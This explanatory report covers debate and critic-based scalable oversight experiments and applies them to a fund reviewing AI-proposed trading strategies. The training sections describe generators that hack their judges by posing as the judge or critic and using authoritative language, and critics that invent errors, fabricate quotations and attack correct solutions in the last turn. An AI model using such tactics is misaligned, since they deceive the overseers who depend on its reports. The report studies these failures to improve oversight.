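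They blamed rhetoric or style for only 8 percent of the mistakes, or about two of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in each condition. This is weak evidence that fluency is harmless, and people may also fail to notice when good writing has swayed them. The consultancy results of Carro and colleagues are less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a false statement about half of the time, and readers came away more confident but no more accurate. In the debates, the same model wrote both sides, so neither side had much of an advantage in style.

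Debate reduced the large effect of judges' prior beliefs, but those beliefs were still a good predictor of the verdict. Judges with the true broad belief were ahead of the others by 42 percentage points before the debate and by 26 afterwards.

Practice and selection, along with verified quotations, may account for some of the difference between 58 percent and 84 or 88 percent. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate, so the judges could learn from mistakes, and Khan and colleagues had trained theirs. Most participants in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were reading such a debate for the first and only time, and many started with a false belief.

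Michael and colleagues examined debates that the judge got wrong. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after a change of mind, before the other side could respond. They suggested requiring at least one more round in both situations. A manager could easily adopt that rule, and it would probably prevent some of these mistakes.

### From a hidden story to a trading strategy

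Some claims in the worked debate can be settled by checking the fund's files, which correspond to the story in the experiments. The fund could copy the quotation tool, using software that marks a passage as genuine only if it matches the log or the code. The results of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues are most relevant to these claims, although a backtest's files are far longer than a short story and harder to interpret.

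The experiment by Carro and colleagues is closer to forecasting, because its judges had only the arguments to go on. But its debates were about established facts, which the debating model probably knew. The side defending the true statement could cite the Concorde's years of passenger service, while its opponent had to explain them away. When two models argue about next year's returns, neither has this advantage, because neither knows the outcome. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect even 58 percent accuracy on a pure forecast.

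The question is also less definite in a debate over trading strategies than in the story experiments, where the right answer was the one the question's author had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues point out that in real use, the meaning of an ambiguous question depends on the judge's aims. A strategy with a maximum drawdown of 30 percent may suit a fund whose investors cannot withdraw for ten years and ruin one whose investors can leave each month, so the debaters need to know which kind of fund they are advising. Michael and colleagues add that a debater might persuade the judge to accept a version of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

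The manager also knows the generator's recommendation from the start. Recchia and colleagues warn that knowing a capable model's answer can bias a judge before any oversight begins. In the worked debate, the manager wrote "accept, 65" after reading the proposal but before the critic responded, so the generator had already influenced that figure. To measure that influence, the manager would have to write down an opinion of momentum strategies in general before reading the proposal, much as Carro and colleagues asked their broad question first.

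These experiments gave judges one right answer and one wrong one, whereas probably far fewer than half of proposed trading strategies are good. Suppose again that 5 of every 100 proposals are good, and that a judge is right 84 percent of the time about good and bad proposals alike. That judge would approve about 4 good strategies and 15 bad ones. A judge who is right 58 percent of the time would approve about 3 good strategies and 40 bad ones.

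## Experiments with weaker models as judges

When the judge is a model, researchers can run thousands of debates for between a few cents and a few dollars each. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced people with weaker models to save money and time, and used fixed answer keys in place of experts. This let them test nine tasks with 128 questions each, in about 5 million model calls.

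The drawback is that a weak model may not make the mistakes a person would. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected many people's false beliefs but few of the models'. Kenton and colleagues also noted that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have weakened the side defending the wrong answer.

### Debate without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four judges, three of them weaker models and the fourth Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

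Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, so a stricter comparison is with the judge answering alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On text questions with no hidden article, debate helped one of the two mid-strength judges and made no clear difference to the other. The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse with debate than alone.

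When the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, a judge who heard only that model was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. When there was no hidden article, the two effects roughly cancelled out. This trade-off is still worthwhile for a manager if most of the strategies they see are bad.

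### A critic that reviews a visible proposal

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) are closer to strategy review, because the judge sees the whole proposal and has to decide whether it is correct. The critic first states whether it agrees with the proposer's solution, and two rounds of speeches follow. Elasky and colleagues compare this form of debate with open consultancy.

The experiments used 976 programming problems, with each program graded on hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. In each of five pairings, the stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and the weaker model judged. All of these models are now less capable than the best ones.

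Their measure, macro-F1, prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is 2h / (2h + f + m), where h is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, f the number of times it gave it wrongly, and m the number of times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 5 of 100 strategies are good, a manager who rejects all of them is right 95 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

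In the table, one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong assessments.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Critic's own score | Judge's score, seeing only the solution | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
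| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.72 | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are not, though the data are consistent with a gain of a few points in those pairings as well. Where debate helped, it mainly made the judge less likely to approve wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, such approvals fell from 18.3 to 8.3 percent of all verdicts. Rejections of correct solutions changed by less than 3 percentage points in all three successful pairings.

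The size of debate's gain over consultancy depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own test. A simpler prompt raised the larger Qwen pairing's consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed its debate score, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this smaller gain the more reliable estimate.

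When a model as strong as the critic replaced the judge in that pairing, the gain shrank to 3.3 points with the original prompt. With the simpler prompt it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. A manager who can already find most faults in a backtest may likewise gain little from a critic.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony. The critic scored well above the judge in the first three pairings, but had almost no advantage or was worse in the last two. It is not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

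Claude Opus reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing a program or constructing a counterexample. The percentages in the table cover only correct verdicts, and no person verified Opus's ratings. Even so, sampling error can't explain the drop in the gpt-oss pairing, where the judge did its own checking in 82 percent of these cases without a critic and 31 percent with one.

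One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program accepted some sums that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge repeated the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum for three nodes is five, the judge tried an impossible sum and found the bug.

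On another problem, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 99 percent.

Critics also made mistakes, most often by missing a real fault, which happened in 7 to 20 percent of all cases. They objected to correct solutions in 3 to 11 percent of programming cases but in less than 2 percent of puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily convince a judge who does not run it. In one example, the critic left out a line that lowered a counter and repeated the mistake after the proposer had pointed it out. So a manager who receives an objection to a backtest's code should have someone run it.

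In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give a reason to doubt how much the judges checked. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of the gap may arise because critics err on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suggest that much of the judges' behaviour is "rubber stamping". In the successful pairings, the judge's score was also within about 3 points of the critic's, so a fund could get nearly the same result by adopting the critic's verdict, along with its mistakes.

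### One critique or a longer exchange

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that message gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases as judges who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. Stopping after the first message reduced the cost of a programming case with the larger Qwen models from about 6 cents to 2, not counting the original solution.

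Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one. The larger Qwen judge did not clearly improve and the smaller one got worse.

A reply may be more useful in a debate about a strategy than in one about a program. A counterexample to a program needs no discussion, because the program either fails on it or doesn't. But in the worked debate, a manager who stopped after the critic's first message would have missed the generator's evidence about bankrupt companies. Rebuttals may also help in training in ways these experiments could not detect.

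### Later results and objections

Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and they describe the two conditions as a well-supported hypothesis, not an established law. In every pairing, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

The June post added three pairings on mathematics problems, with these macro-F1 scores:

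| Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate scored higher than consultancy in all three pairings, significantly in the first two. But every judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after seeing the solution alone, and in two pairings the judge still did worse after the full debate. A manager might therefore judge better by reading the backtest and the critic's message before the generator's reasons.

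A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it can favour a method that just makes the judge reject more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code. If judges had approved solutions at random, but as often as the real judges did, they would have scored only about 1 point higher after debate than after consultancy. The real difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points in that pairing and by about 11 in each of the two puzzle pairings.

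The same reader objected that the system is a "scaffolded grader", not an adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate was not adversarial. Their prompts told the proposer and the critic that they were collaborating and could both win. This isn't a problem for a manager who wants a second opinion on one strategy. But the results cannot show how well a judge would cope with a generator or critic that tried to win by any means, as one trained on the manager's approvals might.

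### Letting the models settle their dispute

Another approach is to have the models look for the source of their disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with two models that had given different answers to an expert-level question. In each of up to five turns, both models identified the "crux", the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, and then either kept their answer or adopted the other's. The judge saw the exchange and gave a final answer.

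On 620 questions where exactly one of the two models was right, two weak judges averaged 62.1 percent accuracy with the new method. They averaged 49.2 percent after a debate in which neither model could change its answer, and 57.0 percent after reading two independent arguments. The new method beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

The judge contributed very little to this result. The models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the one judge checked accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. When both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never noticed. Always following the stronger model of each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6 percent. The method's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges and disappeared for stronger ones. The method also assumes that both models are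 honest.

The crux is still useful if the manager checks it. In the worked debate, one crux was the effect of the missing companies, which an analyst could calculate. If the two models had agreed on an answer, the manager would have learned less, particularly if both models had picked up the same mistaken idea from published research.

### Judges who mistake plausibility for correctness

Seeing a proposed answer can impair a judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested judges without an answer key or a critic on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Many of the answers were convincing because the model that wrote them had been trained on a judge's approval. Zhou concluded that a judge shown an answer scores how plausible it looks, not whether it is correct. Even when told to recompute the solution, the judge accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. When it had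 to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 percent, although it could see the proposed answer throughout.

Adding more judges helped much less. A panel of models from three companies still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though every model had to approve. Having the judge commit to an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a separate programming test, committing first helped a mid-sized judge but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of the smallest judge's own solutions were wrong.

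*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar but weaker effect in models that judge answers about images. Telling the judges to answer the question first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13 percent, and telling them to decide conservatively increased it by 25 percent. The results varied by judge, and the conservative instruction did not help one of them.

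A manager cannot work out next year's return before reading the proposal, but can write down answers to some smaller questions. Given only the trading rule, the manager could estimate its annual cost, or the Sharpe ratio that the best of 200 worthless strategies would show. A large difference from the generator's figures would then be a reason to investigate.

### Oversight as the capability gap grows

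Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another, to measure how oversight changes as models improve. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. If that holds for debates over trading strategies, a fund would gain more from a better judge than it would lose from a more capable generator.

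They then estimated how well a chain of models would work, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 percent in three other games, such as finding a flaw hidden in a program. Success generally declined further as the gap grew. Debate's higher figure is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. These projections come from simplified games and assume that the two debaters do not work together to deceive the judge.

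### A test for a trading desk

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on it. A trading desk could do this with 100 backtests that its analysts have already checked. The analysts would plant one fault in each of 50, such as a price used a day too early, a missing trading cost or a list of companies that includes only survivors. The generator would then write a case for each of the 100.

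One manager would judge each backtest without the critic, and a different manager would judge it after reading the critic's first message. Both would see the files and write down their own cost estimate before reading any arguments. The critic would also give its own verdict on every backtest. The results might look like this:

| | Faulty backtests caught, of 50 | Sound backtests approved, of 50 | Macro-F1 |
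|---|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 25 | 40 | 0.64 |
| Critic alone | 40 | 45 | 0.85 |
| Managers with the critic | 39 | 44 | 0.83 |

These invented results would satisfy the first condition. The critic is right 85 times and the managers 65 times, a gap of 20 percentage points with a standard error of at most about 6. A critic that was right only 70 times would not have shown a clear advantage. The desk should also look at the first two columns separately, because macro-F1 depends on the share of faulty backtests, and that share will differ in real use.

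The third row does not show whether the second condition holds, since managers who simply copied the critic would score about as well. To find out, the desk could add 20 backtests, each with a false message from the critic. Ten messages would describe a nonexistent fault, and ten would approve a backtest with a planted fault. If the managers followed the critic in 18 of the 20 cases, they would be treating its messages as testimony. The desk's software could also record whether they opened the files that show the error.

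Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the set should include mistakes the desk has made. The desk should repeat the test whenever it replaces the generator or the critic, because a new model can change the gap between critic and judge. If the critic has no advantage, the desk needs a better critic. If the managers do not check the critic's claims, the desk could require someone to rerun the relevant calculation before an objection counts.

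## What happens when models are trained by debate

The critics in the previous experiments had not been trained against their judge. In debate training, the generator and the critic face the same judge repeatedly, and its verdicts gradually change their weights. In the most favourable experiment so far, this training made the generator better at mathematics and kept the judge reliable for longer, but the researchers first had to limit how much the critic could write. In another experiment, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

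### How a verdict becomes a reward

In a typical training step, the generator writes several answers to the same question. The judge scores each one, and the training algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the generator's weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used groups of eight answers and divided each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

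Suppose a generator writes four strategies and the judge scores them 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the strategies get weights of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 in the update. The update uses no other information about their quality, so if the first strategy scored 0.75 because the judge overlooked a missing trading cost, the generator becomes more likely to leave out trading costs.

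The critic can learn in the same way, from several critiques of one solution. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the software picks one turn of the debate at random and keeps the earlier turns fixed. The model writes several versions of that turn, and each version leads to its own verdict. Each critique is therefore compared with other critiques of the same solution, so the critic gets no credit just because the solution was bad.

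The generator doesn't have to understand a judge's mistake to exploit it, because an answer that happens to benefit from one scores above average, and training then makes such answers more common. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They suggest that such tricks spread easily because a weakness in the judge may be the same for every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

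Wang measured the effect without a critic, training two very small models on school mathematics problems against several fixed judges. In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judge's approval rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. In one of the worst cases, approval rose from 68 percent to nearly 100 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward.

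Better judges were harder to fool. Late in training, the best judge still approved about half of the wrong answers, and the others approved 76 to 99 percent. In one wrong answer that the best judge accepted, the only mistake was in the last step, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A lead over the generator did not reliably protect a judge. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, though 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the judge's own accuracy.

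### An earlier attempt with hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had adjusted to match human verdicts from earlier experiments. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant in a similar way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

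The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. Their success also carried over to a judge they had not trained against. The correlation between their win rates with the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned habits that worked mainly on one judge. Replies to the opponent made little difference, since judges were right 77 percent of the time after reading a debate and 75 percent after reading two independent arguments.

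In that experiment the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. The results therefore show that training can make debates more informative, but not that it makes a generator choose better answers.

### A generator and critic trained on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its own answer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

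The reward was the average of eight judge votes, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model against the judge without a critic, and also directly on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained only about 2 percentage points, which closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last rows ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45). Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had a single run on true answers.

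The larger difference appeared after the peak. To follow the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. If it later approves 74 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 75 to 94 percent, but its MCC falls to 0.34.

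Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy declined after its peak. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so would not know when to stop training.

The transcripts show that without an opponent, the generator learned to write remarks posing as the judge or the critic, use authoritative language and sometimes declare the problem itself flawed. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained the posed remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the generator mostly avoided these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed the problem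 was flawed.

Debate training was slower. Only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Accuracy stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through. Kenton and colleagues do not know why it stayed below the level reached with true answers, or exactly how the critic kept the judge reliable.

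### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

To test how much the results depended on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. The generator then hacked the judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator respond to the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

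The extra rebuttal round helped the weakened judge pay more attention to the mathematics, even though the critic bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations, and the generator replied with accusations. The researchers call this only tentative evidence in favour of longer debates.

In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to normal. This was probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Training without a critic also overrode the instruction, but the generator then went on to hack the judge.

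They also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors that the judge believed. The judge became less reliable, yet the generator's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues describe these tests as mild, because an instruction is easier to override than a goal learned in training.

### When the critic hacks the judge

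Before Kenton and colleagues set word limits, the critic won almost every debate simply by writing more, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The limits prevented this, though with a limit of 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the debaters.

One proposed explanation for the critic's advantage is that it moves second. The generator has to write a solution that will withstand any objection, while the critic can read that solution before choosing its attack.

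Even the "Honest Broker" critic learned to attack solutions. It often confirmed correct ones early in training but rarely by the end, and it began objecting to ambiguous wording in the problem. Some of its objections were sound, such as those pointing out steps the generator had skipped.

The critic was capable of doing better, since it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when rewarded for judging them accurately. It improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change a verdict. A critic can therefore recognize a correct solution and still have trouble getting the judge to approve it.

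Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at around the same time. The generator in Wells and colleagues' study also became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh and spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The critic took longer to mislead a stronger judge. Simultaneous closing statements would stop the critic from having the last word, but it would still be rewarded for attacking correct solutions.

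The generator can improve while its judge gets worse because, as Arcadia Alignment explains, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. If a judge approves 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training therefore favors correct solutions, even though the judge rejects most of what the generator produces.

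### Picking the best of many samples

Arcadia Alignment approximated training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. Selecting the solutions the judge scored highest imitates the pressure that training puts on a generator, and selecting the most damaging critiques imitates the pressure on a critic.

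The strength of this pressure depends on how many samples compete. If the researchers draw n solutions at random, with replacement, from a pool of N and keep the best, the solution ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite wins about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2 percent for a single draw. Other high-scoring solutions also win more often, and low-scoring ones win less often.

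The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval of the programs and proofs but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this judge hacking. Selection improved accuracy on the puzzles by 20 percentage points even without a critic. Debate did better on programs and puzzles than giving the generator a larger thinking budget, but did worse on proofs.

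Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the generator's accuracy. In one programming case, an ordinary critique lacked a working counterexample and left the wrong solution with a 59 percent chance of winning. The strongest critique included one, and the chance fell to zero. In another case, none of the 50 critiques contained a working counterexample, and selecting the most persuasive one made the outcome worse. The experiment used so few questions that it could have missed a small average benefit.

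In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than looking for the most damaging one. A manager could copy this by asking for several independent critiques and seeing which objections recur.

### Why the three studies differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with hidden reasoning | Qwen3-30B-A3B with restricted reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 without hidden reasoning |
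| Difficulty | Hard mathematics with room to improve | Easier mathematics that the generator had largely mastered | Questions the generator solved at most 60 percent of the time |
| Method | Training both roles | Training both roles | Selecting from samples |
| Generator's accuracy | Higher peak than without a critic, and it lasted | Rose | Rose with a critic, with no clear gain from a stronger one |
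| Judge | Stayed reliable for longer | Rejected more correct solutions | Less judge hacking on programs and proofs |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Wells and colleagues to how difficult the problems were. If a generator already solves most of the problems, the critic can find few real errors, so it has to win by claiming errors that don't exist. Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning, and Kenton and colleagues think they did this to make the problems harder for it. The judge probably mattered too, because the critic in the DeepMind experiment also started bluffing when the researchers weakened the judge.

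Speaking last cannot explain the whole difference, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge stayed reliable. Strict word limits may have made speaking last less of an advantage. Nobody has yet varied difficulty, judge strength and word limits separately in one experiment, so these explanations remain tentative.

Arcadia Alignment's method can only select from what a model already writes, so it cannot produce a new habit that works on every question, as the generator and critic developed in training. This difference may also explain a conflict over whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with fixed weights did no better than no critic. Over a long training run, a generator can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, but it cannot do so when researchers only select among 50 solutions.

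Very small models may not learn the game. Guan and Hou repeated their prover-estimator experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters, and again neither role improved reliably.

### What a fund would risk

All three studies measured success against known answers, and none used a human judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model judge may be much worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when no objective answer exists. Carro and colleagues, reviewing the training studies, call preventing models from exploiting the judge an open challenge.

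The failure that Wells and colleagues observed would be hard to notice at a fund. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed strategies are good. Before training, the judge approves 80 percent of the good strategies and 30 percent of the bad ones, or 40 good and 285 bad. The critic then learns to frighten the judge, who now approves only 20 percent of the good strategies and 4 percent of the bad ones, or 10 good and 38 bad. The fund's results may look better because the share of good strategies among those it buys has risen from 12 to 21 percent, but it now misses 40 good strategies instead of 10.

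The fund could track the strategies it refused, but it would learn little about any one of them from a year of returns. A manager who reads alarming objections every week might also become more cautious in general, whereas the judges in these experiments stayed fixed. If the manager refused every strategy, the generator would stop learning too, because the algorithm reinforces strategies that score above their group's average, and none does when all of them score 0.

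Rewarding the generator for past returns would not make up for the lack of known correct answers. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, the model they trained on true answers did better on the problems in its training data and worse on new ones. A generator trained on a few years of prices could similarly learn chance patterns from those years.

When a critic's claim can be checked, the fund could reward the critic only after checking it. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that the generator's output probably violates, an external validator tests whether it does, and both models are trained on the result. In the 2026 conference version, Wu et al. report that this method improved the factual accuracy of text and the correctness of code, and that critics that learned during training were more effective than fixed ones. At a fund, this could work for objections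 to a backtest, but not for objections about the future.

The fund could keep a set of sound and faulty backtests out of training and show them to the judge at regular intervals to detect whether the critic is winning by frightening the judge. If the judge rejected more of the sound ones over time, the fund would have a reason to stop training. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model in place of an answer key. That model might find more errors in the backtests, but next year's returns would still be unknown.

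A critic trained this way may also be unsuitable for advising the manager. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the generator's first answer and discard the debate. For their purpose, exaggerated or even false criticism is acceptable as long as the generator learns to write better solutions. But a manager deciding on a single strategy has to act on the criticism, and exaggeration could lead the manager to reject a good one. The fund could train its generator against an aggressive critic, then review the resulting strategies with a different model that was never trained to win debates before a judge.

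## Trading simulations with a critic

Several research groups have built trading systems in which models argue about a trade before making it, and have measured what the trades would have earned. ACE-Trader, the system most like a generator paired with a critic, returned 12.4 percent in the first half of 2026, but its designers never ran it without the critic. A Stanford study scored the quality of models' arguments and found almost no relation between the scores and the returns.

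No person judges the arguments in any of these simulations. The models also argue about single trades or about a portfolio for the coming weeks or months, whereas a manager approving a strategy has a trading rule and a backtest to examine. In the simulations, the critic has no backtest to check, so nearly all its objections are forecasts.

### Bull and bear researchers

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for many later systems. Analyst models write reports on a company's accounts, the news, social media and price patterns. A "bull" researcher then argues for buying the shares and a "bear" researcher argues against it. After a number of rounds, another model picks the view that prevailed. A trader model turns that view into an order, three more models argue about the risk, and a model in the role of fund manager approves the trade. A model therefore makes the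 final decision, although a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the output as advice to a human manager.

The same is true of the two systems discussed in most detail below. ACE-Trader has no separate judge, and the generator makes the final decision after reading the critic's objection. In the Stanford system, either a judge model writes the final portfolio or the software averages the agents' proposals.

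Xiao and colleagues tested their system on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares from January to March 2024. It returned between 23 and 27 percent on each, while holding the shares returned −5, 8 and 17 percent. Its Sharpe ratios ran from 5.6 to 8.2, and the highest exceeded the range they had expected. They checked the system's decisions for calculation errors and attributed the result to few losing spells in those months. The annual figures are also hard to reconcile with the quarterly ones. A return of 26.6 percent in three months would compound to about 157 percent a year, but the paper gives 30.5 percent. The paper compared the system with holding the shares and with four simple trading rules, so even a correct figure would not show what the bull and the bear added.

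Other researchers got much weaker results from TradingAgents. Zhou and colleagues, who designed ACE-Trader, ran TradingAgents on 33 US stocks in the first half of 2026, and it lost 9.4 percent. Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, ran it on 13 cryptocurrencies over 1,037 days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.19, compared with 1.14 for an equal-weight portfolio. Both groups were promoting a rival system and had to adapt TradingAgents to their own markets, so they may have understated its performance.

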